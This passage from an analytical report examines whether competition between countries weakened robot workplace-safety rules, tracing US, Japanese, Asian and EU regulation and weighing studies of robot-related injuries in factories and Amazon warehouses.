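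The lockout rule began with a 1979 petition to OSHA from the United Auto Workers, the main union in the industry most exposed to Japanese competition. Industry produced a voluntary lockout standard in 1982, and OSHA used it as a basis for the binding rule rather than as an excuse to stop. Reagan's administration proposed the rule in 1988 and Bush's completed it, while American fear of Japan was near its peak.

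The large number of accidents explains much of the difference between the lockout rule and the robot guidelines. OSHA estimated that the lockout rule would prevent about 120 deaths and tens of thousands of injuries a year across many kinds of machine, which was enough to pass a cost-benefit review. The rule took ten years, about what Control Design describes as normal, though the contest with Japan may have slowed it.

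The rule covers only part of the danger from robots. OSHA's 1987 guidelines listed ten typical robot accidents. Lockout would almost certainly have prevented the one in which a colleague tripped the power switch during maintenance, and probably three more in which workers retrieved parts or made adjustments while the power was on. But it could not have protected the operator whom a robot struck during programming, because programming requires power. It also would not have helped the worker whom a malfunctioning welding robot flung against another machine, unless he was servicing the robot at the time.

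### How much of the missing robot rule the race explains

The race with Japan explains little of why the United States relied on voluntary robot guidelines. No known draft of an American robot rule was dropped after complaints about Japan, as the seat belt rule was. It is harder to rule out that OSHA's leaders may have seen no point in proposing a rule while Congress worried about catching up. The 1983 hearing gives that idea some support, since lawmakers spent their time on jobs and training. But other lawmakers asked OTA to study working conditions, and its report described the hazards in detail.

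Japan's economy stalled in the early 1990s, American fear of it faded, and President Clinton abolished Quayle's council in January 1993, but OSHA still did not write a robot rule. This is the best evidence that the race was not the main cause. Fear of Japan cannot explain the years after it had gone, while the closed shortcut, the slow procedure and the small number of recorded deaths all remained.

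The race may have affected safety rules through the number of robots in use. Japan installed robots faster and had more accidents sooner, while American factories bought fewer, as BXA complained. If so, falling behind reduced the pressure for an American rule because there were fewer robots to hurt anyone, which is nearly the opposite of a country sacrificing safety to catch up.

### Whether the voluntary standard did the same job

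The voluntary standard partly served as a rule. The table shows what American employers had to do from 1990, when the lockout rule took effect, and what the guidelines only recommended.

| Situation | Binding federal rule | Voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Robot running normally | Guard the machine by some effective method | Fence with an interlocked gate, or a fixed fence |
| Repair and cleaning | Shut off and lock out the power, with some exceptions | Lockout, plus release of stored energy |
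| Teaching the robot | No rule specific to robots | Only programmers inside, with the arm limited to 250 mm per second |
| Training | Lockout procedures | Hazards and controls of the particular robot |

The missing rule probably mattered little to the large car companies, which used many of the robots. They had their own standards before R15.06 existed, much as Japan's car factories took precautions before the 1983 ordinance. It probably mattered more to smaller firms, which were less likely to have safety engineers or a copy of the standard. If a firm's only fault was poor training or careless teaching, the guidelines gave an inspector nothing to enforce on a routine visit.

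The difference is clearest in how each country regulated teaching a robot. From 1983, a Japanese employer who let an untrained worker teach a robot was breaking the law, even if nobody got hurt. To cite an American employer for the same practice, OSHA had to show that the practice exposed someone to a recognised and serious hazard.

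## Robot strategies since 2013 and the relaxing of fencing rules

For thirty years Japan's 1983 ordinance kept workers away from all but the weakest moving robots. In December 2013 the Labour Ministry began letting people work without a fence beside robots above the 80-watt limit, under certain conditions. About six months earlier, a Cabinet Office team had proposed the change in a regulatory reform report to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, who was trying to revive the economy.

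According to *Kawasaki Robot e-News* (2013), the reformers thought employers should be able to rely on risk assessments or international standards instead of simply fencing robots in. They did not ask for an amendment to the ordinance. Kawasaki hoped for quick approval so that Japanese factories could become more efficient. The newsletter did not mention accidents, although Kawasaki's robot division was in Akashi, where Kenji Urada had died in 1981.

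The dates count against seeing the rule change as crowding out, with a government in search of growth giving up a safety rule. The ministry had asked its own research institute to study the change in April 2011, twenty months before Abe took office. ISO, the international standards body, had defined collaborative operation in 2006 and revised its robot standard again in 2011. Saito and colleagues, who carried out the study, write that people saw the mismatch between Japan's rules and the ISO standard as a serious problem. Japan had also been aligning its industrial standards with ISO's since it signed a World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade in 1995.

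The report to Abe may still have mattered, since the ministry acted within about six months and ministries can study a question for years. But it probably only sped up a change the ministry was already preparing. Abe's government published its national robot strategy in 2015, after the rule had changed.

### The survey behind the Japanese change

The institute surveyed robot makers and users between August and October 2011, with help from the Japan Robot Association. Thirty-six makers and 14 users answered, a response rate of 44.7%. Of these, 42% expected to permit collaborative operation, and some users already had concrete plans. Most had in mind feeding parts to a robot or changing its tools while it worked. The ministry concluded that it should go ahead.

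That is fairly thin support, because 42% of 50 respondents is only 21. Companies that liked the idea may also have been more likely to reply, and the institute did not survey the workers who would stand next to the robots.

The answers also gave reasons for caution. Forty-four percent of makers and 36% of users collected no information on accidents or incidents. Such a company can still write a risk assessment, but it may well overlook a danger that has already hurt people elsewhere. Over a third of each group had no design criteria for guards and did not know that international standards for them existed. Forty percent of respondents had no colour code for indicator lights, so the same colour could mean different things on neighbouring machines.

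Saito and colleagues therefore proposed that the ministry make risk assessment compulsory and publish guidance on how to do it. They modelled the requirement on the European Union's "technical file", in which a company that makes a machine for the EU market must document its risk assessment and show how the machine meets the safety requirements. Inspectors who have doubts can ask for the file, which is most useful for features they cannot check by looking at the machine.

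The ministry adopted the idea with some modifications. A company that wants collaborative operation has to meet ISO 10218 and keep technical documents. In the institute's proposal, these included the results of the risk assessment and a list of the standards used. Saito and colleagues were still drafting the guidance in 2015, more than a year after the ministry gave permission, although their survey had shown that many companies needed it.

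Relaxing a fencing rule can align it with an international standard, replace one safeguard with another, weaken protection, or do several of these at once. Japan's change did the first two. Whether it also weakened protection depends on how well companies assess risks, and the survey suggests that many were not ready to do this well.

### What takes the place of a fence

ISO 10218 gave companies several measures to choose from, alone or in combination:

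- A monitored stop halts the robot when a person enters the shared space. A separate safety function then watches the arm and cuts the power if it moves more than a set amount.
- A speed limit stops the robot if the arm moves faster than a set speed.
- A force limit keeps any contact weak, either because the robot is built that way or because its controls monitor the force.
- With hand guiding, the worker steers the arm directly, using a device fitted with an emergency stop and an enabling switch that the worker must hold for the arm to move.
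- Distance monitoring keeps a minimum gap between the robot and the person.

These measures depend on the details of their sensors and controls. Suppose a robot needs half a second to detect a person and stop. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second, a speed that safety engineers often assume, covers 0.8 metres in that time. The robot must therefore start responding when the person is at least 0.8 metres away, plus the distance the arm travels before it stops. If a worker fits a heavier tool and the arm takes longer to stop, the old distance is no longer safe.

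A safe force limit depends on what the robot is holding. An arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can cut someone if it holds a sharp piece of sheet metal. A fence protects people in both cases without anyone recalculating the limit.

The new measures can work well. Saito and colleagues built a demonstration robot whose monitored stop detected unintended movement of 0.4 millimetres or less. But they pointed out that ISO 10218 described the measures only in outline, so the designer had to work out speed limits, stopping accuracy and response times from the risk assessment or from other standards. ISO did not publish detailed guidance on collaborative robots, including contact limits for different parts of the body, until 2016. Japanese companies could therefore remove fences more than two years before they had internationally agreed figures for how hard a robot could safely press on someone.

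In 2025 ISO folded that guidance into a new edition of ISO 10218. *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots* (Shida, 2026) reports that the new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and instead classifies the whole application as collaborative or not. This correction is sensible because the tool, the workpiece and the layout can make a gentle arm dangerous.

The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I robots have moving parts that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag) and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. These robots may do some collaborative tasks without additional safety features. All other robots are Class II and need distance monitoring, force limiting or hand guiding if they share a space with people. Their hand-held controls must also have a three-position switch.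 Shida works for a company that sells such switches, so he has an interest in stressing this requirement.

Class I resembles Japan's exemption for weak robots but is much narrower. Power is force multiplied by speed, so an arm working at the Class I limits for both delivers only 12.5 watts at the tool, while Japan's exemption allows motors of up to 80 watts. The comparison is rough, because the Japanese figure is the motor's rated output rather than the power at the tool, but the difference is large. The 2025 edition therefore hardly supports the idea that the rules have loosened in general.

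### Taiwan, South Korea, China and the European Union

Taiwan linked its rule change to industrial policy more openly than Japan did. Its labour agency, OSHA, said that an ageing population was shrinking the workforce and that the cabinet was promoting smarter industry, with robots as a key part. It also cited the hazards of people and robots working together as a reason for the revision.

The Taiwanese agency allowed employees to work with collaborative robots inside the fence under conditions similar to Japan's. The robots must meet Taiwan's national standard, ISO 10218 or a similar standard, and the employer must assess the risks, write a safety assessment report and ensure that employees are safe. Like Japan's change, this aligned the rules with international standards and replaced the fence with other safeguards. It was clearly part of a strategy to automate, but the stated reason was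 a shortage of workers. The agency did not mention a rival country, so it was not justifying the change by international competition.

South Korea's default fencing rule is stricter than Japan's, which has accepted a rope with a sign since 1983. The Korean *Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, in the translation published by Hyundai Robotics, require employers to put a fence at least 1.8 metres high around a working robot. Where a conveyor makes a fence impossible, employers may use a safety mat or light sensors. The two countries' duties for teaching a robot are very similar, and both include written rules on the arm's speed and the signals between workers. This suggests that Korean officials drew on the Japanese ordinance.

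A Korean employer can do without the fence if the labour minister recognises that the robot's safety standard meets Korean or international ones. The article gives no reason for this exemption, but it plainly aligns the rule with those standards. Unlike the Japanese and Taiwanese conditions, it does not itself require a safety report from the employer, although ISO 10218 requires a risk assessment anyway. On paper, so, this exemption comes closest to weakening the safety rules. The Korean inspection rules still require a robot to stop when someone enters its protected area, with some exceptions for collaborative robots.

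South Korea also has a $2.2 billion plan to put a million robots to work by 2030, according to *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank. The government announced the target in 2024, so it cannot explain the exemption, which dates from the 2010s. However, this is the country's fourth such plan, and earlier ones could have influenced the rule.

If racing to automate makes governments loosen fencing rules, the effect should be strongest in China. ITIF reports that China accounted for 54% of the world's robot installations in 2024 and has around 2 million robots in operation. The government's 2023 Robot+ plan aims to increase their use. *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, by CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes targets for sectors such as electronics, cars and energy, backed by provinces that compete to attract robot companies.

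Robot+ promotes the use of robots and did not relax any fencing rule, so it fits none of the three categories. China had already adopted ISO 10218 as its national standard in 2011. The race could still have weakened safety through lax enforcement, which the text of the standards would not reveal. ITIF and CSIS don't help settle this, because they focus on subsidies and output and describe China in order to persuade Washington to spend more on robots.

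The European Union never needed a change like Japan's because its Machinery Directive required makers to protect people from moving parts and document how they had done it, without prescribing a fence for every robot. Japan borrowed from this system in 2013. In 2023 the EU replaced the directive with a regulation due to apply from January 2027. Legislators wanted to cover newer technology and have the same rules apply in every member state.

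The EU regulation is stricter in at least two ways that matter for robots. Makers must consider the risks when people and machines share a space, including psychological stress. An outside body must also check safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour, so a maker's own assurance is not enough for a robot that uses such a component to recognise people. The governments that tightened these rules also want their industries to compete.

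### America's new robot policy

The American robot standard was voluntary, so the United States had no fencing rule to relax. In 2012 the industry committee adopted ISO 10218 as the new edition of R15.06, which made collaborative operation part of the American standard without any government decision. American companies could therefore follow the international approach a year before Japanese ones, even though the United States had no national robot strategy.

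There are now strong calls for a national robot strategy in the United States. ITIF says that the country makes only 5.4% of the world's robot exports and adopts 70% as many robots as its wages would predict. In June 2026, ITIF urged Congress to pass the National Commission on Robotics Act, a bipartisan bill for an 18-member commission that would report within two years on how to restore American leadership in robotics.

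ITIF's list of topics for the commission includes competitiveness, foreign governments' policies, supply chains and how to attract skilled workers, but not worker safety. The commission could still take up safety. CSIS mentions safety only as a benefit of automation, saying that many of the new jobs are "often safer". The 1983 congressional hearing on robots similarly neglected safety, but Congress then had OTA, which studied working conditions in detail. Congress closed OTA in 1995.

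Jeff Burnstein, who supports the bill, heads the Association for Advancing Automation. It absorbed the Robotic Industries Association, which wrote the first R15.06. In *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist* (Zhang, 2026), an interview for the Chinese state-run Global Times, he said that China was ahead because of its long-standing national strategy. He also thought that countries could work together on safety standards for humanoid robots and AI. Such cooperation would be useful because standards for robot arms do not transfer easily to robots with legs, since cutting the power stops an arm but can make a humanoid robot fall on someone.

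The government has concentrated on where robots come from. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots. Models that already have approval can stay on sale, and the Department of War can grant exceptions.

The FCC (2026) gave security reasons, citing a determination by national security agencies that these robots make American supply chains vulnerable and that attackers could take control of them or use them to spy on people. The FCC said it had to follow that determination. The determination refers to the "safety and security" of Americans, but the danger it describes is a cyberattack. That danger is real, and a hijacked robot could injure someone. The FCC's summary does not mention guarding, emergency stops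 or training, which are a separate matter.

The ban's scope confirms that workplace injuries were not the concern. According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the ban excludes fixed industrial robots, the kind that killed the die-cast operator in 1984. It also depends on where a robot is made rather than how it behaves. A robot is exempt if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up at least 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Applicants for an exception must describe their planned hiring, factory space and investment. Sidley describes this as industrial policy carried out through a licensing system.

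The ban could even hinder safety improvements. FCC rules bar makers from using the usual simplified procedure to change a listed device, so without special permission they could not have sent a security patch to robots already in use. The FCC waived this restriction the same day, until at least January 2029, for software updates that reduce harm to consumers. The waiver does not cover hardware changes, so a foreign maker that wanted to fix a dangerous part in an approved model might need an exception first.

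The race with China is much easier to see here than any concern for workers. The determination opens by citing the administration's AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports estimates that Chinese companies have about 85% of the world market for humanoid robots. Kangyuxiao Li, a Morningstar analyst, told the AP that the ban would protect American developers from price competition without materially slowing China down.

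Here, competitiveness framing produced a new restriction. The government was willing to keep a product off the market because of a risk, so a race does not always make it reluctant to regulate. The restriction addressed risks from the rival but not risks to workers. As far as is known, no worker-safety rule for mobile robots was under way for it to crowd out, but it may still show which risks get officials' attention during a race.

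In October 2026 Trump issued a proclamation on industrial robots, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (The White House, 2026), following a Commerce Department investigation that began in September 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* that the department found imports threatened national security because American companies could not make enough of these machines. Trump ordered trade talks and an update within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, he may impose tariffs or quotas.

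The proclamation mentions "security and safety risks" in components from certain foreign entities, but its example is again cybersecurity. The remedies Stan lists all concern trade and investment. Tariffs could affect workers indirectly by making robots more expensive. Factories might then keep older machines longer, although they would also install fewer new ones.

### NIOSH and OSHA in 2025 and 2026

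NIOSH, the federal body best placed to study how new robots injure people, set up a Center for Occupational Robotics Research in 2017. On 1 April 2025 its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, sent dismissal notices to most of the institute's staff, including the safety research division that housed the robotics centre. The department reinstated several hundred people that spring, many of whom worked on miners' lung disease or tested respirators. It withdrew the remaining notices in January 2026.

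This probably interrupted the research on robots for much of a year. During those months, the Commerce Department was investigating the threat from imported robots, while the government had suspended much of its work on the dangers robots pose to employees. The race to automate doesn't explain the cuts, though. The Department of Health and Human Services justified them as a way to save money and merge agencies, and it dismissed thousands of people in other areas of public health at the same time.

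OSHA's recent changes also have a domestic explanation. In July 2025 it proposed removing or loosening many rules, including requirements for lighting on construction sites and for medical checks on some workers who use respirators. The Labor Department said this would reduce burdens on business. The proposals were not specific to robots.

One of them did concern the general duty clause, the main tool OSHA has used after robot deaths. OSHA wanted to stop applying the clause to risks that are an inherent part of a professional activity, such as stunts or contact sports. The clause would probably still cover factory robots, since a manufacturer can guard a robot without changing the nature of the job. But the proposal to narrow the clause suggests that OSHA has little interest in using it in new ways.

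The lockout rule is more likely to change in a way that affects robots. In 2019, during Trump's first term, OSHA asked for comments on whether employers could sometimes rely on computerised controls instead of shutting off all power to a machine. It asked specifically about robots but did not propose a change at that time. Manufacturers had a reasonable case, because modern safety controls are much more reliable than those of 1989 and a full shutdown takes time. Allowing this would replace one safeguard with another, as Japan did with its fences, and safety would again depend on how well companies assess the risks.

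OSHA wrote no robot rules in the 1980s, and a new rule for humanoid or other mobile robots would be harder to issue now than a robot rule would have been then. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one.

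## What robots did to injury rates

The United States never wrote a safety rule specifically for robots, and several governments have let factories remove the fences around their robots. Those decisions matter mainly if more people get hurt as a result. Economists have studied injuries using regional data on factories, while journalists, unions, management researchers and a Senate committee have studied injuries at Amazon's warehouses. Their findings conflict, partly because they count different injuries.

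American employers must record any work injury that requires time off, a change of duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. OSHA has used these records to calculate three rates, which cover all recorded injuries, those that led to days off or to restricted or different work, and only those that led to days off. Each rate is the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A warehouse with 30 cases in 600,000 hours has a rate of 10 injuries per 100 full-time workers. If a worker with a strained wrist spends a week labelling photographs instead of lifting boxes, the case raises the first two rates but not the days-off rate.

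### Factory robots and fewer injuries

*Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American commuting zones, which are local labour markets, from 2005 to 2011. Its injury data came from about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly larger ones in hazardous industries.

Nobody publishes the number of robots in each commuting zone, so the economists estimated it. They multiplied each industry's share of local jobs in 1990 by the number of robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationwide, then added up the results. If carmakers employ 10% of an area's workers and use 100 robots per 1,000 workers, and no other local industry uses robots, the area's exposure is 10 robots per 1,000 workers.

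Factories might buy robots for reasons that also affect safety, such as a bad accident record. To reduce this problem, the economists used robot adoption in nine European countries to predict adoption in the United States. The prediction should reflect the worldwide spread of the technology and exclude factors specific to American industry.

They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure, or 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers, reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.8). That is a fall of about 16% from the sample average of 7.1.

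In an area with 10,000 workers, that means 13.4 more robots and, at the sample's rate, about 117 fewer injuries a year out of 713. Each robot would then prevent nearly nine injuries a year, which is hard to believe. The figure is probably so high because 58% of the sample's records came from manufacturing, the only sector where the economists found a significant effect, of 1.75 fewer injuries per 100 workers. If a tenth of the area's workers are in manufacturing, roughly the national share at the time, the robots would prevent about 18 injuries a year, or a little over one each, which is still a worthwhile gain. The paper's estimate of about $1.7 billion a year in savings is probably too high as well, because it applies the average effect to the whole American workforce.

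The basic finding seems fairly solid, because places that later gained more robots had not already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001, and the result held when the economists allowed for competition from Chinese imports. But they found no significant change in injuries that led to days off work. The robots seem to have prevented mostly milder injuries, although reporting problems may have distorted the days-off figures.

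The German results are in the same direction. Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 people from 1994 to 2016 and linked each person to the robots in the industry where they worked in 1994. People with one standard deviation more exposure to robots were 4% less likely to have a very physically demanding job and 5% less likely to report a disability. About 6.4% of the sample reported a disability, so the 5% difference is roughly three fewer people per thousand. The paper's earlier version, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2020), also reported a 25% lower risk of an accident at work. The 2022 version leaves out of its main results this estimate, which used only a few years of data because the survey had no question about accidents after 1999.

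Robots may have harmed people in other ways. In the United States, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by 10.5% and days of poor mental health by about 15%, with no significant effect on suicides. The figure for deaths may be unreliable, because the paper's average rate of 391 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000 people is about half the American death rate from all causes. Gihleb and colleagues suspect the cause was people's fear for their jobs and wages. They found no significant effect on mental health in Germany, where new service jobs made up for many of the factory jobs that robots replaced. If they are right, robot safety rules could not have prevented these deaths, but help for people who lost work might have.

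Workplaces also became safer in Chinese cities as factories adopted industrial robots, according to a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues described on the economics site VoxDev. China has pushed robots harder than any other country, so this is some evidence that a national drive to automate doesn't have to injure more workers. Robots can reduce injuries by taking over dangerous jobs, so the finding doesn't show that Chinese safety rules worked.

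### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has run warehouses with and without robots at the same time, which makes comparison easier. In a traditional warehouse, workers may walk 10 to 20 miles a day to fetch products. In a robotic one, robots carry the shelves to workers who stand at a station. Managers raised the targets once workers no longer had to walk. Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation based on leaked company records, reports that workers who had picked about 100 items an hour now had to pick up to 400, or one every nine seconds.

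Reveal had weekly injury figures for more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses that handled small and medium-sized goods, the most common type, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at those with robots. *Occupational Health & Safety* reported a similar but smaller gap for 2021 in *Report Shows Injury Rate at Amazon Warehouses is Up From 2020* (2022). Amazon's robotic warehouses had 7.3 serious injuries per 100 workers and its other warehouses had 5.7, a difference of 28%. Those figures come from the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, which analysed data Amazon had sent to OSHA.

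*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) found a more mixed result. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The researchers used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They attributed at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace of work. The rise was sharpest around Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, and the winter holidays, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*.

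The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic warehouses described the work as less exhausting but repetitive, with targets sometimes two to three times as high. The posts can't show how common these experiences are, but they fit a pattern of fewer falls and more strained wrists.

Whether robots reduced the total number of injuries depends on how common severe injuries were beforehand relative to non-severe ones. A traditional warehouse with 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries a year would have 60 severe and 177 non-severe with robots, or 237 in all. The total would fall only if severe injuries had been nearly twice as common as non-severe ones.

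### Why the Amazon figures disagree

Much of the conflict is about which injuries count as serious. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it required time off or job restrictions (Al Elew and Oh, 2020, *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?*). Ravindran and colleagues called an injury severe only if the employee missed work, so many injuries that Reveal counted as serious were non-severe in their study.

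| Analysis | Warehouses and years | Injuries counted | Robotic warehouses compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Most common type, 2016–2019 | Time off or job restrictions | Over 50% higher |
| Occupational Health & Safety, with the unions' figures | Amazon warehouses, 2021 | Serious injuries | 28% higher |
| Ravindran and colleagues | More than 140, 2016–2020 | Missed work | 40% lower |
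| Ravindran and colleagues | The same | No missed work | 77% higher |

Different definitions of serious injury could fully explain the gap between the academic study and Reveal's only if more than three quarters of the serious injuries at traditional warehouses involved restricted duties rather than time off, so some of the gap may have another source. Reveal compared average rates, so a robotic warehouse would look worse if it was newer, was busier or had more inexperienced staff, whatever effect its robots had. Ravindran and colleagues compared changes between groups of warehouses, which removes some lasting differences between them. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) also points out that Reveal's finding is a correlation.

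The academic result has a weakness too, because some of the 40% fall in severe injuries may reflect a change in how Amazon classified injuries. In 2019 Amazon began giving injured workers "temporary light duty", such as labelling photographs to train its software, so that they would not miss work. Reveal found that the rate of injuries with days off then fell, while the rate of injuries with restricted duties rose by just as much. The programme moved injuries from the severe to the non-severe category without preventing any. The safety director for robotic warehouses set out the strategy in an email. If those warehouses used light duty more than the others did, the programme explains some of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it because it began late in the period that the researchers studied.

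Light duty may still be better for workers because they keep their normal pay. Official counts also miss some pain. Fortune (2023) reported on a university survey in which 69% of Amazon warehouse workers said they had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but an injury that someone recovers from at home on an unpaid day may never reach the company's records.

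Amazon disputes most of this. It told senators that it records injuries more thoroughly than other companies, and it said that Reveal's figures were inflated because it gives injured people time to recover. These policies could help explain why Amazon looks worse than its competitors, but they don't easily explain a gap between two groups of its own warehouses, unless the company applied them differently in each.

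Amazon also says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites, both for all recorded injuries and for those that led to days off work. The claim about days off fits the academic study, but the claim about all injuries contradicts the pattern in earlier years. Amazon may have improved its robotic warehouses since then, and the unions' figures already showed the gap shrinking from 54% in 2019 to 28% in 2021. But the robotic sites would also look better if the other sites included places such as delivery depots, where the work is different. Reveal avoided that problem by comparing warehouses of one type.

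### The pace of work

Changing the pace of work while keeping the robots in place is a better test than comparing warehouses. Amazon did this in 2020, when it slowed work during the pandemic. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in a June 2023 letter, printed in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, that injury rates fell by nearly 27% from 2019 to 2020 and rose again once the pace increased. Sanders relied on the unions' analysis, but Amazon accepts the broad trend. Claims Journal (2023) gives the unions' rates as 6.6% in 2020, 7.9% in 2021 and 6.9% in 2022, and notes that Amazon's own report had the same figure for 2022. The pandemic changed many other things, including who came to work, so the slower pace may not explain the whole drop.

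Amazon staff tried to separate the causes of injuries in Project Soteria, a 2020 internal study described in ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. The study found that two temporary policies, more time off and a pause in disciplining workers who missed speed targets, both reduced the risk of injury. The team asked the company to keep them, but managers refused because the change might "negatively impact" productivity.

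This account comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's Democratic majority staff under Sanders. The staff had an interest in choosing damaging documents, and Amazon provided only 285 of the documents they used, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards*. The staff also interviewed 135 workers. Amazon called the documents out of date and the anecdotes unverifiable. Still, an internal study that reached an unwelcome conclusion is better evidence than a union's opinion or the company's denial.

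The report's comparison with other companies is less clear. Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024) says that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, while Michigan Public (2024) says that Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other warehouses. Part of the difference may come from including Amazon in the industry average. Amazon employs about a third of American warehouse workers, so if the average includes it, a rate 30% above the average is about 50% above the rate at other warehouses.

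Amazon replied that speed could not be causing injuries, because its injury rates had fallen over five years while its deliveries got faster. But the company also says that fast delivery does not come from pushing workers harder. Keeping goods closer to customers, for instance, shortens delivery without anyone picking faster. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of the pace inside a warehouse, and the reply does not answer Project Soteria.

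Reveal's documents show how a deadline can lead a company to suspend safety measures. In 2019 Amazon tested rotating workers between jobs to reduce repetitive strain, and injuries fell. Half of the test sites stopped the rotation for Prime Day. In another test, six warehouses closed off their highest and lowest shelves so workers did not have to stretch or bend, but five of them paused the measure before the sale. Nearly 400 serious injuries followed in the week of Prime Day, the worst week of the year. Overtime and new seasonal workers also raised the risk, as the company's safety staff had warned.

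Amazon was competing for customers, not with a foreign rival, and the company rather than a government set safety aside. A rule requiring fences around robots would not have helped, because the robots were not hitting people. In 2015, OSHA warned Amazon about repetitive bending and long shifts at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey and recommended job rotation and an extra rest break. It sent the warning as a hazard alert letter, which does not require an employer to act.

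The rule that warehouses lack is therefore one on repetitive strain. OSHA issued such a rule in November 2000, and Congress repealed it four months later after business groups objected to its cost. The repeal looks like ordinary deregulation rather than a result of the race to automate. At the state level, Washington cited Amazon for the pace of work and linked the company's monitoring and discipline of workers to muscle and joint injuries. A judge dismissed the citations in 2024, and the state appealed.

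### Accidents during maintenance

Injuries from robots striking or crushing people are a different problem, which Japan has studied more closely. *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2012) found that Japanese accidents with industrial robots most often happened after someone entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. This pattern had not changed despite almost thirty years of compulsory safeguards since Kenji Urada's death.

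If fences prevent accidents during normal running, a larger share of the remaining accidents will happen during repairs, so a high share does not mean that the fences failed. Maintenance workers spend far fewer hours near robots than production workers do, so if most accidents happen during maintenance, each hour of it must be much riskier than an hour of production work.

The relaxed fencing rules let people work beside a slow, weak arm during normal operation, when accidents were already less common. But if factories replace fences with sensors that need frequent adjustment, workers may go inside a robot's reach more often. Hoshi and colleagues recommended that manufacturers and installers tell employers about the dangers that remain after all the protective measures, which would most help the people who do repairs.

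### What no study has isolated

A robot's effect on injuries depends largely on which job it takes over. A welding robot keeps people away from the sparks, while a robot that carries shelves leaves a person lifting products at a pace that managers can raise. This probably explains why factory robots reduced milder injuries and warehouse robots increased them. The evidence on pace is weaker but consistent, since injuries fell when Amazon slowed down and rose in its busiest weeks.

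The effect of the rules is much harder to see. No federal robot rule covered the American factories that Gihleb and colleagues studied, so they could not tell whether a binding rule would have reduced injuries further. The Amazon studies have the same limitation. Japan had compulsory rules, but Hoshi and colleagues analysed only accidents that happened there, so they could not tell how many the rules prevented.

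These studies also don't measure whether a contest between nations raises injury rates. The closest research is on trade, and its findings conflict. Gihleb and colleagues cite McManus and Schaur (2016), who found that import competition raised injury rates in the United States, but also an estimate by Lai and colleagues (2019) that rising Chinese imports saved $1.58 billion a year in injury costs. Both could be true if competition closed some factories and made the remaining ones more dangerous. Either way, import competition puts commercial pressure on factories, which is different from a government's talk of winning.

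Japan's rule change in December 2013 offers a better test of the rules themselves. Researchers could compare injuries before and after the change at factories that removed their fences and at similar factories that kept them. They would need to count the hours people spent near the robots, because removing a fence also puts more people within reach of the arm.

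## Whether competition lowers safety: cross-country studies and models of an AI race

Economists have studied whether countries that compete for factories race to the bottom on worker protection. A company that can build in any of several countries may prefer the one where it spends least on protecting workers, which tempts each government to loosen its rules. Warnings of such a race were common in the 1990s, for example in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement.

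Researchers disagreed about whether weak labour protection attracts companies. Some found that investors avoid countries with strong labour standards. But Im and McLaren (2021) note that strong standards can also attract companies, because they help to produce skilled workers and improve a company's image with customers. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, add that a race to the bottom could happen even if investors did not care about standards, as long as politicians believed that they did. Framing safety rules as a matter of competitiveness could work in the same way, by changing how much officials believe a rule will harm their country.

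### Labour standards in 148 countries

Davies and Vadlamannati used an index of workers' collective rights that covers 37 kinds of violation, such as limits on joining a union, bargaining or striking. Twenty-one concern the law. The rest concern what governments and employers actually did, according to the US State Department, the International Labour Organization and an international union confederation. A higher score means better rights.

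The data covered 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. For each country and year, the economists averaged the scores of all the other countries, giving larger economies more weight, and estimated how closely the country's own score followed that average. When the average fell by one point, the country's score fell by about 0.41 points. A drop of 2.4 points, a typical change in the average, therefore lowered a country's score by about one point, or 3.8% of the mean score of 25.7.

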